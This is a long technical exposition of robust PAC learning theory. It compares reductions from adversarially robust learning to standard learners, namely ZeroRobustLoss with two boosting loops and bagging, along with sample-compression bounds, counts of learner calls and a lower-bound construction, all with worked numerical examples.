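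Voting over k classifiers multiplies the VC dimension by about k log k but the dual VC dimension by only about log k. The classifiers can vary independently, so each adds its own set of possible labelings. But they all receive the same input, so in the dual case extra classifiers only lengthen the pattern of labels that an input can produce.

Both results are upper bounds and can be far above the true values. A majority vote of 291 cuts is the same as the middle cut, so the VC dimension and dual dimension of such votes are both still 1. The inequalities give upper bounds of about 3,900 and 13.

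A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Montasser and colleagues objected that d* can be exponential in the number of model parameters, and that the number of calls grows at least linearly with d*. The first point is a serious limitation, but the second does not apply to α-Boost, whose number of rounds depends only on N. A large d* makes the thinned vote larger and its dimensions higher, so more training examples are needed, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

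### Checks during a run

In every round, the algorithm must measure the weighted error on the whole inflated set, using the current weights. Measuring the error only on the entries that A received is not enough, because A may fit those few entries perfectly and still be wrong on most of the weight. If A meets its guarantee, the chance of 12 rejections in a row is below two in a million for any one round, and below half a percent over all 2,322 rounds. A streak that long suggests that each call gives A too few entries, that A does not have the guarantee, or that the data are not robustly realizable.

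If the data are not robustly realizable, the procedure may never finish. In the earlier example with shifts of up to 3, the number 4 enters the inflated set once with each label, so no vote can be right on both entries. Accepting T classifiers would guarantee a vote that is right on both, so the procedure must reach a round where it rejects every classifier. An implementation therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

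The smallest margin is the lowest share of correct voters at any entry. If every accepted classifier had a weighted error of at most 1/3, this share is guaranteed to be at least 5/9 after T rounds. A lower value means the program has a mistake, such as weights that do not match the voters or an error estimated from too few draws. The user can also make fewer calls to the learner by stopping once every entry has reached 5/9 and going on to the thinning step. In the example with a, b and c, this would already be possible after three rounds.

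The program can track the margin just by counting the correct answers at each entry. The same counts determine the weights, since an entry with c correct answers has weight β^c before rescaling. Storing the counts also keeps small weights from being lost to rounding. After 2,322 correct answers, the weight is below 10^(−126), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A billion counts of two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes.

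After sparsification, the user should measure the robust error of the thinned vote, because its members' robust errors are a poor guide to it. In the example with a, b and c, every member has robust error 1 and the vote has robust error 0. For many learners d* is unknown, so there is no formula for the right number of voters. The user can start with a small number and double it until a random sample of that many voters passes the test on every entry.

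Like the robust error after a single call, all of these measurements cover only the perturbations that the user has listed.

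## Carrying robustness from the training set to new examples

ZeroRobustLoss leaves no training example open to attack, but its vote may still fail on new ones. A may return the same classifier in every round, as long as that classifier is right on the whole inflated set, and the vote is then the same as that classifier. In the 2019 construction where proper learners fail, such a classifier can have zero robust error on m training examples but an expected robust error of at least 1/4 on the distribution they came from.

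With finite perturbation sets, robustness on the training set carries over to new examples if there are enough training examples, but the number given by the bound on the robust-loss class grows with log |U|. Montasser and colleagues remove this growth in their 2020 algorithm by running a second boosting loop around ZeroRobustLoss. The second loop is meant to make the final classifier depend on only a few of the training examples, so that the rest can serve as a test. It cannot improve the result on the training set, where the vote is already perfect.

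### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

Suppose a fixed function φ can rebuild the learned classifier from k of the m training examples. The function may have A and the perturbation sets built into it, but the k examples are the only training data it receives. This is called sample compression, and k is the compression size. The other m − k examples influenced the classifier only through the choice of which k to keep. If the classifier is correct on all their perturbations, it has passed something close to a test on fresh data.

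In their 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues turn this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that φ can rebuild from k training examples, and that has zero robust error on the training set, satisfies

robust error ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The proof uses an argument that Littlestone and Warmuth gave for standard error in 1986. If we choose k positions in the training set before looking at the data, the examples at those positions determine the classifier, and the other m − k examples are independent draws. If the robust error is above ε, each of these draws has a chance above ε of having a perturbation that fools the classifier. The chance that no perturbation of any of them fools it is therefore below (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is at most e^(−ε(m−k)). The algorithm chooses its k examples after seeing the data, so we add up this probability over all m^k ordered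 choices. Setting m^k e^(−ε(m−k)) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound on the robust error.

Each example counts as a single pass or fail, however many perturbations it has, so neither |U| nor the VC dimension of the robust-loss class appears in the generalization bound.

For cuts and shifts of up to 2, one training example is enough to reconstruct the predictor, because the smallest-positive-number rule on the inflated set returns the cut at x − 2, where x is the smallest positive training example. With k = 1, the bound guarantees a robust error of at most 5% with 99% confidence from 199 examples, whereas the same rule needed 93 for a standard error of 5%. The bound weakens quickly as the compression size k grows. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, it is 7.4% for k = 10 and 37% for k = 50. From k = 126 on, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

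### The second loop

The voters in a single run of ZeroRobustLoss also come from small samples, but those samples consist of perturbations. To rebuild a voter, φ would need to know which perturbation of each example A received, and there are up to |U| possibilities for each. The number of choices in the proof would rise from m^k to (m|U|)^k, and k ln m in the bound would become k(ln m + ln |U|). The 2020 algorithm avoids this by passing only original examples from the outer loop to the inner one:

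1. Inflate the training set S to a list of N entries, each with weight 1/N.
2. Draw q entries at random according to the weights, where q is of order d d* log d*.
3. Replace each drawn perturbation with the training example it came from. Call the resulting set L.
4. Run ZeroRobustLoss on L. It inflates L, boosts A on all the perturbations, and returns a thinned vote.
5. If the vote mislabels entries with more than 1/3 of the total weight, go back to step 2. Otherwise lower the weights of the entries that it labels correctly, by the same factor as in the inner loop.
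6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are ⌈112 ln N⌉ accepted votes.
7. Pick a random sample of these votes, of order d* log d*, and take their majority. If the result mislabels any entry, pick again. Otherwise return it.

The final classifier is a majority vote of majority votes.

ZeroRobustLoss can act as the learner here because its vote is right on every perturbation of every example in L, including the q entries from step 2. Since q matches the VC dimension of the thinned votes, there is a positive chance that every thinned vote that is right on the q entries has a weighted error below 1/3 on the full list. Increasing q by a constant factor brings this chance as close to 1 as desired. Boosting then guarantees that at least 5/9 of the accepted votes are right at each of the N entries.

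The example with four numbers illustrates step 3. Suppose q = 2 and the outer loop draws 3, labeled negative, and 9, labeled positive. The number 3 is a perturbation of both 1 and 2, and 9 is a perturbation of both 7 and 8. Suppose the procedure maps 3 back to 2 and 9 back to 8. ZeroRobustLoss then inflates 2 and 8 to the numbers from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and returns the cut at 6. Anyone who has A, the perturbation sets and the pair 2 and 8 can repeat this and get the same cut.

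If the outer loop instead gave 3 and 9 directly to A, A would return the cut at 9. The pair 2 and 8 does not determine that cut, because A might have received 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 as the perturbation of 8. Mapping back discards which perturbation came up. Inflating again makes up for the loss, since a vote that is right on all perturbations of 8 is also right on 9. Montasser and colleagues call step 3 the projection and describe it as "crucial" to the proof.

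ZeroRobustLoss also makes random choices. We can make φ a fixed function by drawing these choices from a random seed set before the training data arrive, so that the same L always produces the same vote.

### Where |U| leaves the sample bound

Each accepted vote needs q examples to rebuild. Before step 7 there are ⌈112 ln N⌉ votes, and N is at most m|U|, so rebuilding all of them takes

O(d d* log d*) × O(log m + log |U|)

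examples. The size of the perturbation sets is still there. Step 7 reduces the number of votes to the order of their dual VC dimension, which is O(d* log d*) regardless of how many rounds the loop has run. The compression size becomes

k = O(d d* log d*) × O(d* log d*) = O(d d*² log² d*),

and |U| is gone. It remains to put this k into the compression bound and find the m that brings the robust error down to ε.

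The result is the main theorem of the 2020 paper. Write K for d d*² log² d*, where d and d* are the dimensions of im(A). For any finite perturbation sets and any robustly realizable distribution, the algorithm returns a classifier with robust error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using

m = O( (K/ε) log(K/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) ) training examples and

O( (log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ) ) calls to A.

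The two-loop sample bound does not depend on |U|, the number of perturbations per example, but a single loop can give a better bound when |U| is moderate. Suppose A needs on the order of d examples to reach an error of 1/3, as an ERM does. One run of ZeroRobustLoss on the whole training set then gives a vote that φ can rebuild from about d d* perturbations, each of which contributes ln m + ln |U| to the bound. With two loops, each stored example contributes only ln m, but there are about d* log² d* times as many of them.

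For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each, ln m + ln |U| is 20.7, which is three times ln m. Ignoring constants, the single loop then needs fewer labels when d* is 3 or more, and it makes less than a two-thousandth of the calls. For the greyscale images, ln |U| is 861, so the sum is about 126 times ln m. With d* = 10, d* log² d* is about 53, which is less than 126, so the second loop would need fewer labels.

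### Counting the calls

For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each, N is a billion and the outer loop runs for 2,322 rounds. Each round runs ZeroRobustLoss on a set no larger than the training set, which takes at most another 2,322 rounds. The total is at most 2,322², or about 5.4 million accepted calls. An accepted call takes at most 1.5 attempts on average, so the expected number of calls is at most about 8.1 million. The log(1/δ) term in the theorem allows for runs with more rejections than expected. The 8.1 million excludes any votes rejected in step 5, each of which wastes a whole inner run.

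The estimate is somewhat high because L is usually much smaller than S. For cuts, four draws are enough in step 2, so the inner list has at most 4 million entries and the inner loop takes 1,703 rounds, which makes about 4 million accepted calls. Changing the step size reduces the number of calls more. With β = 5/8, a loop reaches the same majority of 5/9 in 780 rounds, and the two loops together make at most about 608,000 accepted calls.

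With four entries per call, the 4 million calls for cuts process 16 million entries, far fewer than the 4.6 billion that a single call on the inflated set would need. But the algorithm is impractical if each run of the learner takes a lot of computation. Squaring the logarithm also makes the number of calls too large when the perturbation sets are very large. For the greyscale images, each loop would take 97,241 rounds, for a total of about 9.5 billion calls. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Montasser and colleagues objected to the square for this reason. If each pixel can change independently, log |U| is proportional to the number of pixels, so the number of calls grows with the square of that number.

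For cuts, 1,000 examples are enough for a useful guarantee. The final vote is again a single cut that φ can rebuild from one example, and its robust error is at most 1.2% with 99% confidence. For most other classes, the compression size would be far above 126, and the bound would be uninformative for a classifier trained on 1,000 examples. Estimating the robust error on held-out examples would be better.

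### The robust ERM version of 2019

The outer loop is older than the inner one. Montasser and colleagues used it in 2019 to prove that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets. Their version used robust ERM where the later algorithm uses ZeroRobustLoss.

The 2019 learner runs robust ERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is of order d, and collects the resulting classifiers. It then keeps one representative perturbation for each pattern of answers that these classifiers give. For any weights on the representatives, there is a sample of n of them such that every classifier in C that is correct on the sample has weighted error below 1/3. The original examples behind this sample form a subset on which the learner has already run robust ERM, so one of the collected classifiers has weighted error below 1/3. The learner boosts these classifiers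 and reduces the vote to order d* members. Each member depends on n examples, so the compression size is O(d d*).

This takes an enormous number of calls. With 1,000 training examples and n = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets, and each needs its own run of robust ERM. The list of representatives can be just as unmanageable. The paper's bound on its length is (e²m/d)^(d d*), which is already about 1.9 × 10^14 for m = 1,000 and d = d* = 2. In orders of magnitude, the 2019 learner and the reduction compare as follows:

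| | 2019 learner | 2020 reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure run on each small set | robust ERM | ZeroRobustLoss |
| Examples in each small set | d | d d* log d* |
| Voters after thinning | d* | d* log d* |
| Compression size | d d* | d d*² log² d* |
| Calls | m^d, to robust ERM | (log m + log \|U\|)², to A |
| Infinite perturbation sets | allowed | not allowed |

The method makes m^d calls because it allows infinite perturbation sets. If the list of perturbations is finite, the outer loop can work on it directly and call robust ERM about once per round. The compression size has an additional factor of d* log² d* because a standard learner can be used to simulate robust ERM only by voting, and the votes form a richer class than the individual predictors. This makes the small sets larger and increases the number of voters needed after thinning.

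According to the meta-review of the paper by Montasser and colleagues, the learnability result was already known from 2019, and the new contribution is the reduction to standard learning. In 2026, Montasser proved that bagging removes the factor d* from the sample size for learners that can call robust ERM.

### When the dual dimension is exponential

The reviewer's objection that d* may be exponentially large has the most force against the sample bound, where d* appears squared. Take a robust error of 5% with 99% confidence and a million perturbations per example, and set all the hidden constants to 1, which is generous to the algorithm. For two classes with d = 10, the compression bound and the count of rounds give:

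| d* | Stored examples, K | Training examples | Accepted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,300 | 1.5 million | 10 million |
| 2,047, the largest possible | 2.4 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 million |

NeurIPS published a reply to the reviews conceding that the number of calls can be exponential in the VC dimension. The published theorem gives a better bound. Since d* affects the number of calls only through log m, this number grows no faster than d² for fixed ε, δ and |U|, even in the worst case.

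For some natural classes, d* is only polynomial in d. The paper's lemma on the dual dimension of votes shows that these include neural networks with threshold activations, whose units output one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. The sample bound for such networks is polynomial in d, although the square of d* can still make it far larger than the number of examples that standard learning needs.

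## Using bagging in place of the outer boosting loop

The outer boosting loop carries robustness over to new examples, but it squares the number of rounds and puts a second factor of d* into the number of training examples. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, is a simpler way to build a vote. It runs a learner on independent random resamples of the training data and takes the majority. In 2026 Montasser proved that this is enough when the learner is robust ERM. For every robustly realizable distribution and any perturbation sets, including infinite ones, the vote after n training examples has robust error

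O( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither d* nor |U| appears in this bound. ZeroRobustLoss can take the place of robust ERM, which turns the theorem into a reduction to standard learning.

### The algorithm

Number the training examples from 1 to n. The algorithm trains N voters, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ), and does the following for each of them:

1. Pick a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
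2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples. This resample is called a bootstrap.
3. Run robust ERM on the bootstrap.

It then returns the majority vote of the N classifiers.

With 1,000 examples, the bootstrap for a voter with t = 400 consists of 400 draws from the first 400 examples and contains about 253 different ones. Averaged over t, a bootstrap contains about 395 different examples.

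The final vote may fail on some training examples. Each of the first 250 examples is in about 63% of the bootstraps, and robust ERM is right on all perturbations of every example it receives, so a large majority vote is very likely right on all perturbations of these examples too. Later examples are in fewer bootstraps, and example 1,000 is in none. A nonzero robust training error would mean that the two-loop algorithm had failed, but bagging can produce one in a successful run.

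### A robust vote of fragile classifiers

Voting lowers the robust error of robust ERM in the 2019 construction that defeats proper learners, where a single run has expected robust error at least 1/4. Suppose robust ERM runs on many independent samples of m examples each, and the resulting classifiers vote. No perturbation fools two different classifiers, so a perturbation can fool the vote only if more than half of the runs return the same classifier. If that classifier fails on j of the 2m inputs that occur, robust ERM can return it only when the sample contains none of those j inputs, which has probability (1 − j/2m)^m. For j ≥ 2, this is at most 1/e, or about 37%. A classifier that more than half of the runs return therefore fails on at most one input, so the vote has robust error at most 1/(2m).

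The general proof compares two quantities. Let f_S be the classifier that robust ERM returns on a random sample S of n examples. The expected robust error of a single run is

E over (x, y) and S [ max over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ],

where the adversary chooses z after seeing f_S. Moving the maximum outside the average over S gives

The quantity is E over (x, y) [ a(x, y) ], where a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ f_S(z) ≠ y ].

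Now the adversary has to choose one z for all samples at once. The first quantity can stay above a constant for every n, as the 2019 construction shows. Montasser's key lemma is that a(x, y) is nevertheless small for most examples:

Pr[ a(x, y) ≥ θ ] ≤ c d / (θ² n) for a universal constant c.

### Fixing the adversary's choice

To prove the lemma, Montasser fixes the adversary's choice in advance with a map φ that assigns one perturbation φ(x) to each input x, and judges every classifier only by its label at φ(x). If the classifiers in C shatter a set of inputs when judged this way, C also shatters the corresponding perturbations, so the VC dimension is still at most d. The robust-loss class can have a much larger dimension because the worst perturbation may differ between classifiers. Robust ERM makes no mistakes on any perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x), so for a fixed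 φ it is an ordinary learner that fits its training data exactly.

Let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that the largest share of the classifiers f_S misclassify. If no perturbation attains the maximum, one that comes arbitrarily close suffices. The map φ depends on the learner, the distribution and the sample size, but not on any particular sample, so it counts as fixed.

What remains is a question about standard learning: how often do independent runs make a mistake at the same point? The answer comes from Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. Let p(x) be the probability that a run on n random examples is wrong at x, and let G be the set of points where p(x) > a. An average run is wrong on more than a share a of G, so with probability at least a/2 a run is wrong on more than a share a/2 of it. But a run is right on all its training examples, including those that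 fall in G. If G had a large probability β, about βn examples would fall there, and a classifier from a class of small VC dimension could hardly fit them all and still be wrong on so much of G. Working this out gives

Pr[ p(x) > a ] ≤ (160 / (an)) (d ln(e/a) + 1).

Multiplying by 2a and integrating over a from 0 to 1 gives E[p(x)²] ≤ 320(2d + 1)/n ≤ 960d/n. The factor a, which comes from squaring, cancels the 1/a in the bound. The classical bound on E[p(x)] lacks this factor, and using it would add a factor of log(n/d). With φ chosen as above, p(x) = a(x, y), so Markov's inequality gives the key lemma with c = 960.

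E[p(x)²] is also the probability that two independent runs are both wrong at a random point. This is why three runs are enough for standard learning, since a vote of three is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) proved that such a vote has the optimal expected error, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy extended the result to high probability. Three voters are not enough for robustness in general, because an adversary who knows the three classifiers can search U(x) for a perturbation where two of them are wrong. Such a perturbation may exist for most inputs even if two runs are rarely both wrong at any fixed perturbation. The vote has to be reliable on all perturbations at once, and Montasser proves that in the worst case this takes at least d* calls to robust ERM.

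### From fresh samples to bootstraps

The lemma concerns many independent samples, but the learner has only one training set. Montasser bridges the gap by leaving out one example at a time. Take n fixed examples and let the distribution in the lemma be uniform over them. A sample of n − 1 draws misses example i with probability

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ 1/e.

If the sample contains example i, robust ERM is right on all its perturbations, so every mistake at a perturbation z of example i comes from samples that miss it. Hence

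Pr[ wrong at z ] ≥ (1/e) × Pr[ wrong at z, given that the sample misses example i ].

Samples that miss example i are exactly the bootstraps of the other n − 1 examples. If a vote over all those bootstraps is wrong at z, then at least half of them give a classifier that is wrong at z, and so do at least 1/(2e), or 18%, of all samples. By the lemma with θ = 1/(2e), the vote trained without example i can therefore fail on i for at most about 4e²cd of the n examples, however large n is. A new example is in the same position as the one left out, so the expected robust error is O(d/n).

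A bound on the expected error alone gives a poor guarantee at high confidence, since Markov's inequality would multiply it by 1/δ. The random lengths t reduce this factor to an added logarithm. For each t, let B_t be the vote over all bootstraps of the first t examples, and test it on example t + 1. Since B_t does not depend on example t + 1, the result is an unbiased estimate of its robust error. If we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to be the last, so the probability of a failed test is the leave-one-out rate, O(d)/(t + 1). For t from n/4 to n − 1, these rates add up to O(d) × ln 4. Concentration inequalities keep the number of failed tests close to both this sum and the sum of the robust errors, adding O(log(1/δ)) to the bound. The average robust error of the votes B_t is therefore O((d + log(1/δ))/n). Montasser takes this technique, called suffix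 averaging, from a 2023 paper by Aden-Ali and colleagues.

The average of all the B_t is one large vote, and picking a random t and then a random bootstrap draws one of its voters. The proof applies the leave-one-out bound at a stricter level, where B_t fails on an example if at most 7/8 of its voters are right at some perturbation. If at most 3/4 of the voters in the large vote are right at some perturbation, then at least 1/7 of the B_t fail there. The stricter level and the factor of 7 change only the constant, so on all but an O((d + log(1/δ))/n) fraction of fresh examples, more than 3/4 of the voters are right at every perturbation.

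The last step, sparsification, again takes a random sample of the voters, this time of order d* + log(1/δ). The estimated share of correct voters can be off by up to 1/4 without losing the majority, compared with 1/18 after boosting, so bagging needs 16 voters per unit of d* instead of 324. Bagging can also choose the sample first and train only those voters, whereas boosting has to train all its voters before sampling from them.

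### A shorter proof with a smaller constant

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same sample bound with binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2. The full version runs robust ERM on all 2^n subsets of the training set, and its leave-one-out bound has an elementary proof.

Let q be the number of examples on which the vote trained without them fails, and choose a perturbation for each where that vote is wrong. Half of all subsets omit a given one of these examples, and at least half of those give a classifier that is wrong at its chosen perturbation. At least a quarter of all subsets are therefore wrong there. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of the chosen perturbations. By Sauer's lemma, classifiers in C can show at most (eq/d)^d patterns of mistakes on these q points, so at least 2^n / (16(eq/d)^d)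 subsets share a single pattern. But a classifier that is wrong on an example's perturbation cannot have had that example in its subset. All the subsets that share the pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do. Therefore

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d,

which is impossible once q reaches 60d.

Montasser's leave-one-out argument, with c = 960, gives about 28,000d instead. Following the constants through the rest of the proof gives a robust error bound of about 31 million × d/n, which is too large to guarantee anything for a training set of ordinary size. Combining the 60d with Montasser's constants for suffix averaging gives about 580 d/n for a majority over the full binomial votes. The large constant therefore comes from the method of proof, and either algorithm could perform much better than both figures.

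Some applications need a single classifier from C instead of a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that binomial bagging can provide one if C has a finite projection number k. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers in C, some member of C agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. For cuts, k = 2, because the majority vote is the middle cut. In general, the number of examples needed is of order (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε. The method has to find the agreeing member of C, which requires knowledge of the class that a reduction does not have.

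### Comparison for learners with robust ERM

The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues needs about d d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of n^d calls to robust ERM. Bagging needs about d/ε examples and on the order of d* calls. With 16(d* + log(2/δ)) voters, a class with d* = 10 takes about 245 calls at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

The factor d* now appears in the number of calls instead of the number of examples. In a compression argument, the bound grows with the number of stored examples, so a vote with more members needs more training data. The leave-one-out argument depends on how often different runs make the same mistake, which adding voters does not increase.

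Montasser also points out that the runs on different bootstraps can be done in parallel. This is less of an advantage over the 2019 learner than it seems, because that learner's calls to robust ERM are also independent of one another, and only the later boosting over the collected classifiers is sequential. The advantage is larger over the 2020 reduction, where every call to A depends on the result of the previous one.

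### ZeroRobustLoss on each bootstrap

Montasser notes that the theorem improves earlier reductions that imitate robust ERM with a weaker tool, but gives an explicit new bound only for a reduction that uses an attack oracle. Running ZeroRobustLoss on each bootstrap sample gives the bound for a standard learner, if the proof still holds when ZeroRobustLoss replaces robust ERM.

The theorem assumes a deterministic robust ERM, and fixing the random seed in advance makes ZeroRobustLoss deterministic, as in the two-loop algorithm. For a given seed, the procedure may repeat a step forever on some training sets, but for almost every seed these sets have total probability zero, which the proof allows. The voters can also use separate seeds. The bound on E[p_r(x)²] holds for each seed r, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the same bound holds when p_r(x) is replaced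 by its average over all seeds.

The returned classifiers must also come from a fixed class of finite VC dimension. The thinned votes form such a class if the number of voters in each is fixed in advance, on the order of d*. This class has VC dimension O(d d* log d*) and dual VC dimension O(d* log d*), where d and d* are now the VC and dual VC dimensions of im(A). A program that keeps doubling the number of voters until the thinned vote passes its test must cap that number, because otherwise the class of possible votes has no fixed dimension.

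Finally, each classifier must have zero robust error on its own bootstrap. Montasser and colleagues proved that ZeroRobustLoss achieves this on robustly realizable data, and every bootstrap of such data is also robustly realizable. The theorem as stated also requires the voters' class to contain classifiers with robust error arbitrarily close to zero, which may not hold for votes of classifiers from im(A). The proof uses this condition only to ensure that the labels are consistent and that robust ERM makes no training mistakes. Here, the labels are consistent because C contains a robust classifier, and ZeroRobustLoss makes no training mistakes.

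All the conditions therefore hold, and putting the dimensions of the thinned votes into the theorem gives

n = O( (d d* log d* + log(1/δ)) / ε ) training examples and

O( (d* log d* + log(1/δ)) × (log n + log |U|) ) calls to A.

The first factor in the number of calls is the number of bootstraps, and the second is the number of boosting rounds on each. Rejected classifiers raise the expected number of calls by at most half. The logarithm of |U| is no longer squared, but the number of calls now includes a factor of d*.

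The table compares three procedures for d = 10, a million perturbations per example, a robust error of 5% and 99% confidence. The unspecified constants in the sample bounds are set to 1, as in the earlier comparison. The calculations use 112 ln N rounds for each boosting loop and 16 bootstraps per unit of d* log d* + log(1/δ).

| Procedure | Examples, d* = 10 | Accepted calls, d* = 10 | Examples, d* = 2,047 | Accepted calls, d* = 2,047 |
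|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRobustLoss once, on all the data | 49,000 | 2,800 | 12 million | 3,400 |
| Two boosting loops | 1.5 million | 10 million | 1.4 trillion | 22 million |
| Bagging with ZeroRobustLoss | 4,700 | 1.1 million | 3.1 million | 805 million |

Bagging needs the fewest examples in both cases. With these constants, it also makes fewer calls than the two loops when d* is below about 70. Its advantage grows with the size of the perturbation sets. For the greyscale images with 3^784 perturbations each and d* = 10, bagging makes about 43 million accepted calls, compared with 9.6 billion for the two loops.

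A single run of ZeroRobustLoss makes by far the fewest calls, so at a million perturbations it is the better choice if labels are easy to get and training runs take a lot of compute. However, its sample bound grows with log |U|. For the greyscale images, it needs about 1.7 million examples when d* = 10, while bagging still needs 4,700.

For cuts, a direct calculation gives the number of voters without unspecified constants. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 48 bootstraps are enough to estimate every vote share to within 1/4 with probability at least 99.5%. With 1,000 examples and a million perturbations of each, bagging makes at most about 111,000 accepted calls, compared with about 4 million for the two loops.

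Bagging saves even more time if many machines are available, because the bootstraps can run in parallel. The boosting rounds inside ZeroRobustLoss still have to run one after another. In this example, at most 2,322 accepted calls have to run in sequence, instead of 4 million.

### An exact ERM on inflated bootstraps

If A is an exact ERM for C and the data are robustly realizable, one call on the inflated bootstrap does the work of robust ERM, so no boosting is necessary. Bagging then needs only

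O( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε ) training examples and O( d* + log(1/δ) ) calls to A,

where d and d* are the dimensions of C. The number of calls does not depend on |U|. This is consistent with the lower bound of log |U| / log(2/ε) calls, because that bound assumes that each call may return a classifier with error up to ε, and here the error on the inflated bootstrap is zero.

Larger perturbation sets make each call larger instead. With 1,000 examples and a million perturbations each, an average bootstrap inflates to about 395 million entries, not counting repeats. Together, the 48 calls for cuts process about 19 times as much data as a single call on the full inflated set. The calls can run in parallel, but each machine needs room for its own inflated bootstrap.

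A single exact call on the whole inflated set needs about d log |U| / ε examples, so bagging removes the factor log |U| at the price of about d* calls. Whether this reduces the number of examples that can be guaranteed depends on the constants. Combining the earlier count of label patterns with the standard bound for learners that fit their data exactly, a single call needs at most

n = (2/ε) ( d log₂(2e|U|n/d) + log₂(2/δ) )

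examples. For d = 10, a robust error of 5%, 99% confidence and a million perturbations per example, this is about 13,400. The full binomial vote, at about 580 d/n, needs about 117,000 for the same guarantee. For the greyscale images, the single call needs about 505,000 examples, while the figure for the vote stays at 117,000. That figure assumes robust ERM runs on every subset, and a vote over a random sample of subsets has a larger constant.

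## The fewest calls that any reduction can make

Unless the learner fits its data exactly, every known reduction needs more calls as |U| grows, and bagging multiplies the number of calls by roughly d*. Two lower bounds limit how much a better algorithm could reduce the number of calls. One, from 2020, depends on |U| and applies to learners that are accurate only to within ε. The other, from 2026, depends on d* and applies even to reductions that can call robust ERM.

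### A target hidden among mistakes

The theory of boosting already gave an easy lower bound of order log |U|, but its learner returns classifiers from a class whose VC dimension is proportional to |U|. A simpler learner might have needed fewer calls. Montasser and colleagues ruled this out. They proved that, for some target and some learner with error at most ε, any reduction needs at least

log |U| / log(2/ε)

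calls, even though the learner's classifiers come from a class of VC dimension 1.

The proof starts with |U|^10 points that occur only as perturbations. A classifier h₁ labels half of them positive and half negative, and each half is divided into groups of |U| points. To hide the target h*, the proof defines it by flipping h₁'s labels on a randomly chosen fraction ε/2 of the points in each group. It then pairs each positive group with a negative one and swaps their flipped points, so that h* gives every point in a group the same label. Each new group is the perturbation set of one input, which has the same label as the group. The distribution is uniform over these |U|^9 inputs, and h* has zero robust error on it.

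A chain of classifiers h₂, h₃, … leads from h₁ to h*. In every group, each classifier corrects all but a random fraction ε/2 of the previous one's mistakes, so the T-th still makes |U|(ε/2)^T mistakes. This number is at least one as long as T ≤ log |U| / log(2/ε), which gives the bound.

The learner has access to the whole chain, including the target h*. Given a distribution over points, it returns the first classifier in the chain whose error on that distribution is at most ε. This satisfies the learner's guarantee while revealing as little as possible about h*. The chain has VC dimension 1 because a point's label changes at most once along it, so two points can receive at most three of the four combinations of labels.

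For a small instance, take |U| = 512 and ε = 1/4. Each classifier then leaves one eighth of the previous mistakes:

| Classifier | Mistakes per group of 512 | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reduction can move along this chain as boosting does. It has the correct label for every perturbation of its training examples, so once it has h₁, it can find the perturbations that h₁ mislabels. If it submits only those points, h₁ has error 1 on them and h₂ has error 1/8, so the learner returns h₂. Submitting the points that h₂ mislabels then produces h₃, and submitting those that h₃ mislabels produces the target.

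Suppose the reduction stops after three calls, which return the classifiers h₁, h₂ and h₃. Consider 512 points that h₁ labels positive, none of them a perturbation of a training example. All three classifiers label 449 of these points positive, but the true label of one of the 449 is negative, and the reduction cannot identify that point. If it labels all 449 positive, it fails on the negative input that has this point as a perturbation. If it labels the wrong point negative, it also fails on a positive input.

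The general argument compares the odd point with one of the others. The returned classifiers treat the two alike, so either could be the negative one. If a classifier gives both the same label, it is wrong on one of them. If it gives them different labels, it is equally likely to be wrong on both or on neither. The reduction therefore fails, on average, on at least one of the two inputs that belong to each unseen pair of groups. A training set of |U|^9/8 examples can include examples from at most a quarter of the pairs, so the expected robust error is above 1/4 as long as the target stays hidden.

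How long the target stays hidden depends on how far the reduction can advance with one call. The reduction does not know which mistakes the next classifier will make, so that classifier has expected error at most ε/2 on any data the reduction submits. By Markov's inequality, there is at most a 1/2 probability that the classifier's error exceeds ε and the learner skips it. The published proof concludes that the target stays hidden through T calls with probability at least 2^(−T). This bound is technically enough, because robust PAC learning requires success at every confidence level, but for 20 calls it is less than one in a million.

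The classifier j places ahead has expected error at most (ε/2)^j, so the learner skips it with probability at most (ε/2)^j/ε. Summing these probabilities over j shows that a call advances by at most two places on average. A reduction that makes only a quarter of log |U| / log(2/ε) calls therefore misses the target about half the time, so the lower bound still holds up to a constant factor.

### The conditions, and the single exact call

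The theorem holds for a specially built perturbation map, not for every natural one. The domain must contain at least |U|^(10|U|) inputs, which for |U| = 512 is a number with 13,872 digits. The set of all greyscale images with 784 pixels and 256 levels is large enough only for |U| up to 95. The domain is so large because the reduction may know the whole perturbation map. If the map contained only the groups in use, the reduction could work out the target from it, so the proof adds a pair of inputs for every possible set of |U| points. If the reduction saw only the perturbations of its training examples, the proof would not need these extra inputs, and a domain of roughly |U|^10 inputs would be enough.

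The limit of |U|^9/8 training examples is about 3 × 10^23 for |U| = 512.

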